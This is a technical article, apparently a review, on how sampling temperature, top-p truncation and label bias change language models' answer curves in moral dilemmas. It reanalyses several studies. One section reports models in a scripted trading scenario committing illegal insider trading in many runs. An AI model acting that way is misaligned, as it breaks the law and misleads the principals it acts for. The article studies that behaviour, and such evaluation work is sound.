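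The best safeguard is to plot each order separately before averaging. Buchanan and Foster also average the logit gaps instead of the choice shares, taking half the difference between the label gaps in the two orders. At n = 16 this gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, the underlying gap, and the premium disappears. Someone who has sampled answers but no logits can convert each order's share to log odds and average those, unless the answers in either order are unanimous.

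### Reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a reasoning trace, visible or hidden, is still a series of ordinary tokens. An early difference can therefore change everything that follows, and the probability of the final answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

P(A) = Σ P(trace) · P(A | trace)

Temperature affects every token in every trace. To get the probability of a whole path, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) applies the earlier rule separately at each step, raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them, then multiplies the resulting probabilities of the path's tokens.

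Suppose a model's answer depends only on the first token of its reasoning, and that token has four options with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The first option always leads to answer A and the others always lead to B. At temperature one, P(A) is 0.4, so the model answers B in 60% of runs. At T = 0.5, the weights become 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and P(A) rises to 0.16/0.28 = 0.57. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model always picks the first option, so P(A) is 1.

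Greedy decoding can return a verdict that only a minority of samples reach, because it compares openings one at a time and ignores how many of them lead to the same conclusion. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that it maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole text. The greedy trace may also be very improbable. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, sampling at temperature one would produce that trace about once in 38,000 runs.

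Temperature can also move the midpoint when several openings lead to the same answer. Suppose one opening leads to "break" and has a logit of 1.5(x − 3), while three openings lead to "keep" and have logits of zero. The midpoint is 8 people under greedy decoding, 10.3 at T = 0.5, 13.3 at T = 1 and 22.1 at T = 2. (At T = 1 and about 11 people, the "break" opening has a probability of 0.4 and each "keep" opening has a probability of 0.2.) The arithmetic is the same as for an answer with three spellings, but here the experimenter can't list the alternatives. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 tokens. With many branching points, the shifts may add up or cancel out, and there is no general rule for predicting the direction.

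The experimenter also can't work out the answer shares at one temperature from those at another. Squaring the shares 0.4 and 0.6 and rescaling predicts a P(A) of 0.31 at T = 0.5, but the true value is 0.57. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that raising the probabilities of complete replies to a power doesn't work in general either. In its example, the opening token a leads to one reply with weight 0.40, and b leads to two replies with weights of 0.25 each. At T = 0.5 the software squares the weights of the openings, 0.40 and 0.50, and favours b by 0.25 to 0.16. Squaring the weights of the complete replies would favour a by 0.16 to 0.125. Low temperature thus favours an opening with several weak continuations over one with a single strong continuation.

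Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing the temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". This seems too strong for a choice between two single tokens, because the more likely token stays more likely and the old probabilities determine the new ones. It is a fair description of a model that reasons first, since temperature changes which arguments the model has written by the time it answers.

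Some evidence suggests that early tokens matter this much in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), researchers made Google's PaLM-2 Large start with a token other than its top choice and then continue greedily. With ordinary greedy decoding, the model answered a question about whether a year was even or odd with an immediate and often wrong guess, but some of the other first tokens led it to reason step by step. These problems had correct answers, and early tokens may matter more or less in value dilemmas.

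The experimenter can use the same technique as a check by fixing each of the likeliest openings in turn, sampling several continuations from each, and seeing whether the verdict depends on the opening. The experimenter can also compare the greedy verdict with the majority verdict from about a hundred full samples at temperature one. With that many samples, a true share of 40% is about two standard errors below 50%. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) uses this kind of majority vote to solve reasoning problems. In a value dilemma, the majority verdict describes what the model would usually answer at that temperature, but it isn't more correct than the greedy verdict.

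### Truncated sampling

Before drawing a token, software often removes the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature first, then top-k, then top-p.

With two possible answers and a top-p of 0.9, truncation removes the less likely answer when its probability is 10% or less. In the running example at temperature one, the shares at n = 4, 8 and 16 don't change. At n = 32 the true share of "keep" is about 5%, and truncation reduces it to zero. The same happens to "break" at n = 2. The midpoint doesn't move, but the unanimous answers at both ends make the curve look steeper. A logistic fit to the seven levels gives a slope of about 1.9 instead of 1.5, and collecting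 more answers doesn't correct this error.

Because temperature is applied before top-p and top-k truncation, lowering it also widens the range of stakes over which answers are unanimous. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* ran its Llama models at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 1. In the running example, the Llama settings would leave mixed answers only at n = 8, so the fit would have no finite slope. The GPT settings would recover the full curve. Two models with identical logits would therefore have looked very different under these settings, with the one using the Llama settings appearing far more decisive.

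Truncation can also move the midpoint when an answer has several spellings. In the example with one A token at 0.45 and two B tokens at 0.27 each, a top-p of 0.7 or a top-k of 2 keeps A and only one of the B tokens. This raises P(A) from 0.45 to 0.62 with no change in temperature.

Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by setting top-p to 1, which keeps the whole vocabulary. This has almost no downside for one-token answers, but it can introduce errors into long reasoning. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. An experimenter who samples reasoning traces may therefore have good reason to use some truncation, but should then keep the same setting for every model and temperature.

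*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures how often the tokens that people write fall outside the set that a sampler keeps. An experimenter who has the answer probabilities can make a similar count here by reporting the number of stakes levels at which truncation makes one answer impossible. An experimenter without them can repeat a few levels near the ends of the curve with top-p set to 1 and top-k switched off, and see whether the missing answers reappear. If a provider fixes these settings, an abrupt drop in the less common answer's share from about 10% to zero as the stakes rise would suggest truncation.

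### A constant bias toward one label

A constant bias toward one label shifts the midpoint by an amount that does not depend on temperature. Suppose the model adds 0.69 logits to "break" at all levels of the stakes because of a bias toward that label. The gap becomes 1.5(x − 3) + 0.69, and the midpoint at temperature one is 5.8 people. A second spelling of "break" gives an identical curve at that temperature, since ln 2 is 0.69. At T = 2, the second spelling moves the midpoint to 4.2 people, but the constant bias leaves it at 5.8 because temperature divides the whole gap, including the bias.

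Repeating an experiment at several temperatures can therefore distinguish a constant bias from alternative spellings or miscounted refusals. It can't reveal the bias, because a midpoint of 5.8 people at every temperature looks the same as a stable exchange rate. To find the bias, the experimenter has to swap the labels and see whether the midpoint moves.

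## Experiments that vary the temperature

Several research teams have put the same questions to language models at different temperatures, usually to check that some other finding didn't depend on the setting. Five of these experiments are relevant to the algebra, and they cover a moral questionnaire, preferences between outcomes, gambles, organ allocation and insider trading. None of them both raises the stakes of a dilemma and changes the temperature, so they only indirectly test the main prediction that the slope falls as b/T while the midpoint stays the same.

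### Checking the setting against the arithmetic

An experimenter who sets the temperature in a request to a provider's computer may reasonably wonder whether it has the effect the formula predicts. The best evidence comes from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025), which used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a set of 30 questions from moral psychology. Half ask how relevant some consideration is to right and wrong, and half ask how far the respondent agrees with a moral statement. The models answered every question in the role of each of 100 invented people. They had to begin with a digit from 0 to 5 and explain the rating afterwards, so each rating was a single token with no reasoning before it.

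The team read the log-probabilities of the six digits from five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1) and calculated how the ratings would be distributed at other temperatures. They then drew 50 real answers to every question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these samples agreed well with the calculated curves. The temperature setting therefore seems to divide the logits as it should for one-token answers from these models. However, the comparison covers two averages over 3,000 combinations of persona and question, so errors on individual questions could have cancelled out.

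Of the two averages, "moral robustness", which is one divided by the typical standard deviation of repeated ratings, fell quickly as the temperature rose. "Moral susceptibility", which measures how much a model's average rating differs from persona to persona, changed less.

Temperature can change the average rating on a scale. Suppose a rating of 5 has a logit of 2.0, ratings of 4 and 3 have logits of 1.5 each, and the other ratings have negligible probability. The average rating is 4.2 at T = 1, 4.4 at T = 0.5 and 5 under greedy decoding. In a two-answer choice, changing the temperature can't move an answer's probability from one side of 50% to the other, but the average on a scale with more than two answers has no equivalent limit.

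Costa and colleagues also found that the models' robustness scores moved further apart as the temperature fell, although their order stayed the same. The algebra predicts something like this. For example, two models might each choose between two neighbouring ratings, one with a logit gap of 0.2 and the other with a gap of 0.5. At T = 1 the standard deviations of their ratings are nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. At T = 0.1 they are 0.32 and 0.08, so the second model looks four times as robust. The team's main comparison of 15 models used T = 0.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was roughly 33 times as robust as the lowest scorers. It may well be the steadiest model at other temperatures too, but the factor of 33 applies only at T = 0.1.

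### A correlation above 0.99

To check their main results, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures. The average utilities of the outcomes correlated above 0.99 between temperatures in both models. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per prompt affected the averages more than the temperature did.

The high correlation between utilities measured at different temperatures is good evidence that temperature barely changes how these models rank outcomes overall. It can't test the slope, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three outcomes have utilities of 1, 2 and 4 at one temperature and 0.5, 1 and 2 at another, the correlation is exactly one, even though every difference has halved. Both the b/T rule and the rival hypothesis that temperature has no effect on the slope predict a correlation of one.

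Exchange rates are a harder case, since a change of scale alone would leave them intact. A correlation across a varied list depends mostly on the large differences. The list in this study includes receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid causing global devastation, which any sensible fit will put far apart. But an exchange rate depends on much smaller differences, such as the one between saving ten people in one country and saving twelve in another.

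Exchange rates can change substantially even when utilities are highly correlated, as an example with invented numbers shows. With a correlation of 0.99, an outcome's utility could typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If doubling the number of lives saved adds 0.1 standard deviations, a difference of that size would change the exchange rate by a factor of about 2.6. A ratio of ten lives to one could become 26 to one, or four to one, without the correlation dropping below 0.99. The actual correlations may be higher and the errors smaller.

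The exchange rates also depend on how well the logarithmic curves fit the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues drop a case if the mean squared error exceeds 0.05, which still allows a typical error of about 0.22 on utilities that run from roughly −3 to 3. Calculating the exchange rates separately at each temperature would directly test whether they change with temperature, and would need no new kind of data.

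### A slope that falls with temperature

Helzner estimated the sensitivity of models' choices to expected utility, a fitted number that plays the same part as the slope of a choice curve. He gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two kinds of problem at five temperatures each. In one, the models chose among insurance claims that might warrant investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns, with prizes from nothing to three dollars, and the contents of some urns were left partly unknown. Neither problem is a moral dilemma or has a midpoint between two values.

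On a utility scale of 0 to 1, a model with a sensitivity of 110 picks the better of two options about 75% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.01. With a sensitivity of 52, it does so about 63% of the time. Each estimate is based on about 300 choices, from roughly 100 problems shown in three orders.

The table shows the estimates for GPT-4o on the urn gambles and two predictions calculated from them. The b/T column is the estimate at T = 1 divided by the temperature.

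| Temperature | Fitted sensitivity (90% interval) | b/T prediction | b/T plus a fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 (74–167) | unlimited | 110 |
| 0.3 | 107 (73–164) | 280 | 103 |
| 0.7 | 100 (65–155) | 120 | 83 |
| 1.0 | 84 (57–126) | 84 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 52 (36–80) | 56 | 52 |

Helzner puts the probability that the sensitivity trends downward at 98% for the gambles and 99% for the insurance claims. He is much less sure that it falls at every step (9% for the gambles), because neighbouring estimates overlap so much.

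Between T = 1 and T = 1.5, the fitted sensitivity falls about as much as b/T predicts, but the match is poor at lower temperatures. At T = 0.3 the sensitivity is well under half the predicted 280, and at T = 0 it is finite, whereas b/T grows without limit as T approaches 0. If b/T held throughout, multiplying each estimate by its temperature would always give the same product. For the four temperatures above zero, from lowest to highest, the products are 32, 70, 84 and 78.

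Those figures look as if they reflect two independent sources of noise, one that grows with temperature and one that doesn't. The last column gives a rough calculation based on this idea, taking the reciprocal of the sensitivity as the total noise and adding the two noises as squares. The fixed noise is set to match the estimate at T = 0, where it is the only noise, and the noise proportional to T is set to match the estimate at T = 1.5. The other three values fall inside their 90% intervals, which is encouraging, but intervals this wide would also allow other explanations.

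### Noise from a model that doesn't fit

The fixed noise is not necessarily randomness in GPT-4o. In a statistical fit, any choice that departs from the fit's predictions counts as noise, even if the language model would make that choice every time.

Suppose, for example, that in the dilemma about keeping a confidence, the model under greedy decoding follows a strict rule and breaks the confidence when at least four children or at least sixteen adults are at risk. An experimenter who uses both versions equally often and doesn't record which one was used sees 0% "break" at 1 and 2 people, 50% at 4 and 8, and 100% from 16 upwards. A logistic fit has a midpoint of 5.7 people and a slope of about 1.9 logits per doubling. The fitted curve looks about as gradual as the one from sampling at temperature one, even though nothing in the model was random.

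Helzner's fit could easily contain this kind of error. The language model first writes a short assessment of each claim or gamble. Another program turns the text into 32 numbers, and the fit infers beliefs and expected utilities from them. Anything in the text that swayed the choice but was lost in the conversion would show up as noise, as would a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. Helzner warns that a low sensitivity could equally come from a decision-maker that maximises something other than expected utility, chooses by a different kind of rule, or has mixed preferences within a session.

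However, a finite sensitivity at T = 0 doesn't prove misfit, because the prior would have kept the estimate finite even if GPT-4o had followed expected utility perfectly. For the gambles, about 90% of the prior lay between 10 and 124. The estimate of 110 is near the top of that range, so the prior may well have held it down. But the data narrowed the uncertainty to about a third of its starting width, and the downward trend held under three alternative priors. Misfit is probably part of the reason the estimate is finite, but how much it contributes is unknown.

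The usual diagnostic checks can't determine the proportion either. Helzner found that simulated choices from the fitted model resembled the real ones in all 20 conditions. But a model with enough noise can reproduce the overall frequencies even if it attributes the noise to the wrong source.

Temperature also affected two stages of this experiment, because the model sampled its written assessments at the same temperature as its choices. Assessments sampled at a higher temperature might describe the gambles less accurately, which would lower the sensitivity even if the final choice were greedy. An experimenter could separate the two effects by generating the assessments once and varying the temperature only for the choice.

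### The flat result for Claude

As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66 on the gambles and 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 on the insurance claims. Helzner detected no trend in either task.

He also calculated that the insurance experiment could have detected a trend only if the sensitivity fell by about 36 between T = 0 and T = 1, roughly half its average value. GPT-4o's trend on the same task was about 25 per unit of temperature, so the experiment would probably have missed a trend of that size in Claude. He didn't do this calculation for the gambles, but the uncertainty there was also large.

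The two models are also hard to compare because Helzner tested GPT-4o at temperatures up to 1.5, while Anthropic's interface accepted nothing above 1. On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimate fell by about a quarter between 0 and 1, and more than half of its total fall came above 1. On the insurance task, the probability that GPT-4o's trend was steeper than Claude's stayed at 82% when Helzner left out GPT-4o's results at 1.5. This suggests that temperature may work differently in the two models, but it falls well short of showing that it does.

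### Kidney choices that flip and flip back

Two of the five experiments involve real conflicts between values. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients in each of 14 pairs differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. The models answered all 14 in one conversation, with their earlier answers in the context. The team ran 60 conversations per model at T = 1 and, as a check, ten each at T = 0 and T = 2.

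Most of the preferred patients stayed the same when the temperature changed. This is a weak test, because the answers were already lopsided at T = 1. Depending on the model, an average of 0.2% to 6.2% of answers went against the model's usual choice, compared with 17.3% for the human participants. If a model gives the minority answer 2% of the time, doubling the temperature should raise that to about 12%. For a pair of patients that differed in all three attributes, GPT-4o gave the minority answer 2% of the time at T = 1 and 10% at T = 2, the closest rate to 12% that ten conversations could produce.

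The choices in two pairs depended strongly on temperature. The patients in pair 6 differed only in drinking, and those in pair 9 only in number of dependents. At T = 1, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker and the patient with more dependents. At T = 0 and T = 2, it always chose the heavier drinker and the patient with fewer dependents. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same choices, and DeepSeek-R1 differed in only a few answers.

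Dividing a single gap by T can't reverse a choice. Alternative spellings or reasoning before the answer can, but to explain these results they would have to turn a unanimous choice into its opposite and then back again, on the same two pairs, in four models from three developers, which seems very unlikely.

A clerical error would explain these reversals better. The rows for pairs 6 and 9 may have been swapped in the records for T = 0 and T = 2, since swapping them back removes all of the reversals. Claude 3.5 Haiku at T = 0 would then also favour the patient with fewer dependents 30% of the time in pair 9, matching its rate in three other pairs where one patient has more dependents. However, Dickerson and colleagues report the reversals as a finding, and a simple swap doesn't explain why two Gemini models don't show them. Someone would have to check the original transcripts to find out whether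 the rows were swapped.

Smaller signs also suggest that the T = 1 conversations differed from the others in more than temperature. In pair 13, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 gave the minority answer 10%, 18% and 20% of the time at T = 1. Doubling the temperature should have raised those shares to 25%, 32% and 33%, but none of the three models gave that answer in any of its ten conversations at T = 2. At those higher shares, the chance of never seeing the answer in ten conversations is about 6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2% for each of the others. Earlier answers stay in the conversation, so a difference in an early pair could have carried over to this one. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would remove that possibility.

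Claude 3.5 Haiku also split its answers five to five on one pair at T = 0, where greedy decoding should give ten identical conversations. At T = 2 it produced gibberish.

### The insider-trading sweep

The experiment with the most closely spaced temperatures is in an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026). They used a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), in which a scripted history leads a model that trades stocks to a decision about illegal insider trading. They ran seven models through it at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each and no top-p truncation. The stakes stayed the same, so each model's results show how one point on its choice curve moves with temperature.

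| Model | Share of runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59–76%, declining slightly as T rises |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |

If a model chooses between two answers whose logits differ by a fixed gap, the share of the less common answer should rise from zero towards 50% as the temperature increases, without reaching it. Qwen3's results come fairly close to this pattern. A gap that gives 30% at T = 0.7 predicts 12% at T = 0.3 and 36% at T = 1. Libert and colleagues report that over half of the rise came by T = 0.3, which implies a share of at least about 16% there, and that the share then levelled off near 30%. These differences from the prediction are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

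DeepSeek's share rises from 5.3% to 53.3%, a change of 48 percentage points and the largest in the sweep. Under the simple rule, the share shouldn't exceed 50%, but 53.3% of 300 runs is only about one standard error above that. The decline at higher temperatures is harder to explain under that rule, because the share should keep approaching 50%. DeepSeek may have been writing different things before it acted, so that temperature affected that text as well as the decision itself. The published shares aren't enough to confirm this.

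In this scenario, DeepSeek rarely broke the law at T = 0 but did so in more than half the runs at T = 0.6. Testing only at T = 0 would have missed the higher rate. Whatever the reason for the change, the rate that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model is the one at the temperature they plan to use.

Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature and found that the share varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. If those figures are the distance between the highest and lowest of the six results, chance alone would produce about 7 points for a true share of 50% and 3 points for a share of 5%, which makes the size of the variation less surprising. But it is odd that the variation persisted at T = 0, where greedy decoding should remove it completely. Mistral's share was similarly odd, because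 it was somewhere between 59% and 76% even at T = 0, when it should have been either 0% or 100%.

Wording mattered more than temperature. With the temperature fixed at 0.7, the team changed details such as the company's name and the phrasing of messages. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in none of the runs under some company names and in 88.7% under others. A temperature sweep with one version of a prompt therefore measures temperature's effect on that version, and a different version could start from a very different gap.

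### The sweep that would test the midpoint

None of these five studies fits the midpoint of a graded dilemma at more than one temperature. The main experiment by Libert and colleagues comes closest. It used three dilemmas at five levels of stakes, with five paraphrases of each and 100 answers per combination. In one dilemma, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, so its choice curve must cross 50% between them. But the experiment ran only at T = 0.7, and the team scored the curves without fitting midpoints.

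One of Libert and colleagues' scores, decisiveness, depends directly on temperature. It is 1 when a model's answers are unanimous at every level and 0 when they split evenly at every level. The invented model from the earlier sections would score 0.80 at T = 0.5, 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.34 at T = 2 with the same logits. Libert and colleagues argue from the insider-trading sweep that the failures they document aren't artefacts of the temperature. That is plausible for sensitivity to paraphrasing, which they saw on a very large scale. The claim needs a separate test for decisiveness, since they ran the sweep on another scenario and didn't calculate the score.

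A proper test would need no more answers than that study collected. Each model gave 3,500 answers per dilemma, enough for 100 answers at each combination of five temperatures and seven levels of stakes. In the running example, this would detect a midpoint shift of about 15% between T = 0.5 and T = 1. The experimenter would also need to balance the option orders and report refusals separately.

### Older models, narrow ranges and missing controls

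Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and models of a similar age. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered at only one temperature. Post-training can change how far apart a model's logits are, so a slope measured in GPT-4o is a poor guide to the slope in later models. The algebra for one-token answers should still hold in those models if the software actually divides the logits by T.

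The most important missing evidence is on models that reason before answering, because temperature could plausibly move their midpoints. The few tested in these experiments reveal little about whether it does. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to trade illegally at every temperature, and a share of illegal trades that stays at zero doesn't show the size of the gap between trading and refusing. Libert and colleagues suggest that such models may simply recognise the scenario, which was published years earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in the kidney study, but the puzzle over pairs 6 and 9 makes its results hard to use.

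Experimenters can't always use the temperatures they want. Anthropic's maximum of 1 restricted half of Helzner's design to a narrow range, whereas GPT-4o could be set to 2 in the kidney study. Costa and colleagues calculated curves only for OpenAI models, because their method needs log-probabilities, which many providers don't return. A provider can also change the temperature range or remove the setting when it releases a new model, so researchers should record the model version, the date and the range that the interface accepted.

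An interface may also accept a temperature setting and ignore it. Results would then be the same at every temperature, and a refusal rate of 100% would look the same whether or not the setting worked. To rule this out, the experimenter can use a control question, a one-word choice on which the model splits 70 to 30 at T = 1, and repeat it at T = 0.5. If the setting works, the split should be about 84 to 16.

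## Evidence from the answer probabilities themselves

In several 2026 studies, researchers read answer probabilities directly for at least some of their models instead of estimating them from samples. Their results help show whether the slope of a choice curve reflects anything besides temperature, and whether the spread in a model's answers looks like error around one ranking of its options or movement among several rankings.

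### From stance to logit gap to answer

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others. In each dilemma, one option follows a moral rule and the other breaks it for the greater good.

The models rated each course of action separately on a numerical scale. Huang varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, and the phrasing of the question ("acceptable", "right" or "should"). Huang then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for the rule-following course from the average for the rule-breaking one. The difference, θ, is the model's stance on that dilemma and runs from −1 to 1. Most of the models also stated a decision in their own words, and the median correlation between θ and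 the stances inferred from those statements was 0.87.

The models then had to answer yes-or-no questions about the same dilemmas. Huang fitted these answers with

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function. This is a choice curve with the model's stance on the horizontal axis instead of the stakes. The plus and minus signs stand for two versions of each question. "Yes" endorses the rule-breaking course if the question is "Do you approve?", and "no" endorses it if the question is "Do you oppose?". The number m is how far the version shifts the curve, so the two midpoints are at −m and m. The number s is the width of the curve, and its slope is 1/s logits per unit of θ.

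Every model answered at temperature one, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, which corresponds to slopes from about 33 to 1. Differences in how the models used the rating scale explain little of this variation, because every model's stances covered between 1.35 and 1.98 of the 2 available units. The smallest values shouldn't be taken literally. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03, which is close to the case where the answers switch all at once and a logistic fit has no best slope.

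Outsiders cannot inspect how a company samples from its closed models, so Huang also tested two models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B. For each, Huang compared the log odds of the sampled answers with the log odds calculated from the logits. If sampling at temperature one follows the formula, the two should be equal. The first column of numbers shows the temperature at which they matched best.

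| Model | Effective temperature | s without reasoning | s with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.00 | 0.295 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.145 |

Enabling reasoning roughly halved s in both models, although the rule for turning logits into answers stayed the same. Huang explains this as a chain with two stages. The model's stance determines the logit gap, on a scale set by s, and the logit gap then determines the odds of each answer, on a scale set by T. Together they give

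P = σ((θ ± m)/(sT))

Suppose Qwen leans slightly towards breaking the rule, with θ = 0.2 and m = 0. Without reasoning, the gap is 0.74 logits, and 68% of its answers at temperature one endorse breaking the rule. With reasoning, the gap is 1.38 logits and the share is 80%. Lowering the temperature to 0.54 without reasoning would also give 80%. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell these two changes apart, but someone who saw the logits could, because the gap would be 1.38 with reasoning and still 0.74 at the lower temperature.

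Two models, both of similar size, are thin support for a general claim. Nemotron's stances also varied little across the dilemmas (standard deviation 0.174), so its curve covers a narrow range of θ. Qwen's effective temperature was measurably below one, between about 0.88 and 0.93, so its sampled answers were slightly more one-sided than its logits predicted. Truncated sampling could cause a difference in this direction, but other causes are possible.

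The chain also describes a statistical relationship, and no one has found θ inside the network. θ comes from the same model's ratings, a separate set of answers, so s measures how closely the model's yes-or-no answers follow its ratings.

Huang tested whether m and s carry over to new dilemmas. Before looking at Claude Haiku 4.5's yes-or-no answers to ten of them, Huang used the earlier values of m and s to predict how strongly the wording and the order of the options would shift those answers. The average predicted effects were −0.44 for wording and −0.37 for order, close to the observed −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For order, assuming that the earlier average would stay the same worked better than using m and s.

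### Wording matters more than repetition

The width s also includes any variation that θ fails to predict. Huang pools 12 phrasings of every yes-or-no question, so s is larger when a model gives firm but conflicting answers to different phrasings.

Qwen's ratings came close to this pattern of firm but conflicting answers. Its stance on the same dilemma had a spread of 0.345 between equivalent versions of the rating question. Across repeats of a single version, the median spread was zero, and 69% of the versions showed no variation. Random sampling can't explain differences that stay the same on every repeat. Reasoning cut the inconsistency between versions by more than half.

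The closed models sampled at temperature one showed a milder form of the same pattern. In the median case, differences between versions of the question accounted for 90% of the variance in a model's measured stance on a dilemma, and differences between repeats accounted for the other 10%. About 40% of the rating questions got the same answer on every repeat. Asking one version of a question hundreds of times would therefore not have reduced most of the variation.

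Some of that variation may be reasonable. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" made the largest difference, and a person can consistently think an act is acceptable without thinking anyone should do it. The effects Huang found in the yes-or-no answers are harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed the rule-breaking course 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did, because it answered "no" to nearly everything. Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to its position as the last option. Fewer than half of that model's question blocks had a complete set of usable answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Reasoning reduced the 91-point gap by 70 points.

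Answers can be biased even when the difference between "approve" and "oppose" is small. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was only 8 points, in the direction opposite to a bias toward "yes". But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna favoured whichever label stood for the affirmative verdict by 42 points. That figure fell to 13 when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so the measured size of a wording effect depends on how the experimenter changes the wording.

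The difference between the answers to the two versions of a question also depends on temperature. Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.3. On a dilemma where the model's stance is neutral, the two versions give 58% and 42% at T = 1, a difference of 17 points before rounding. At T = 0.25 they give 79% and 21%, a difference of 58 points. On a dilemma where θ is 0.6, the difference is 7 points at T = 1 and almost nothing at T = 0.25. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the bias look larger on close dilemmas and smaller on the rest. The shift m stays at 0.1 throughout, for the same reason that changing the temperature doesn't move a midpoint.

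### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

A decision-maker's answers could vary because it makes errors in applying one fixed ranking of moral values, or because it holds several rankings and uses a different one on each occasion. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) compared both descriptions with the answer probabilities of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast.

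They used seven principles from moral psychology, including fairness, loyalty, and care for others' physical well-being. Each question described two situations that violated different principles and asked which was morally worse, with "1" or "2" as the only permitted answers. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the answers to all 21 form one choice set. Six levels of severity, two presentation orders and five models gave 60 choice sets. Severity changed in both situations together, so the experiment doesn't trace a choice curve. The team turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" at temperature one.

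They applied three tests to each choice set:

- It fits one ranking at the 50% level if some ordering of the seven principles agrees with the more likely answer for every pair.
- It fits one ranking at the 90% level if, in addition, every one of those answers has a probability of at least 0.9.
- It fits a mixture if some weighted combination of the 5,040 possible orderings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

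A mixture of consistent rankings can look inconsistent. If a model uses the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often, it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, although every single answer comes from a consistent ranking. But a mixture can't produce every pattern. If a model always prefers x to y and y to z, every ranking it uses puts x above z, so it must also always prefer x to z.

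Of the 60 choice sets, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50% level, 8 fitted one at the 90% level, and 13 fitted a mixture of several rankings. All 13 were among the 36, so no set fitted only a mixture. A single ranking with errors therefore describes these answers at temperature one better than a mixture does, though it leaves 24 sets unexplained.

Most of those 24 failures are minor. Each set contains 35 triples of principles, and a set fails the 50% test if the preferences within even one triple run in a circle. The tables list 39 circular triples among 2,100, or 1.9%, and 15 of the 24 failing sets have only one. Choosing at random would make a quarter of the triples circular. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices often have no stable ranking behind them, but the choices come close to having one within a single presentation order.

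The mixture results are a bigger problem for the standard statistical fits. Thurstone's model is a mixture of complete orderings, because the fluctuating impressions of the items put them in some complete order on every occasion. His model therefore can't exactly fit the 47 sets that failed the mixture test. The test doesn't measure the size of the misfit, but even a small one can't be attributed to sampling error, because the probabilities were read directly from the language model.

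### What temperature does to the three tests

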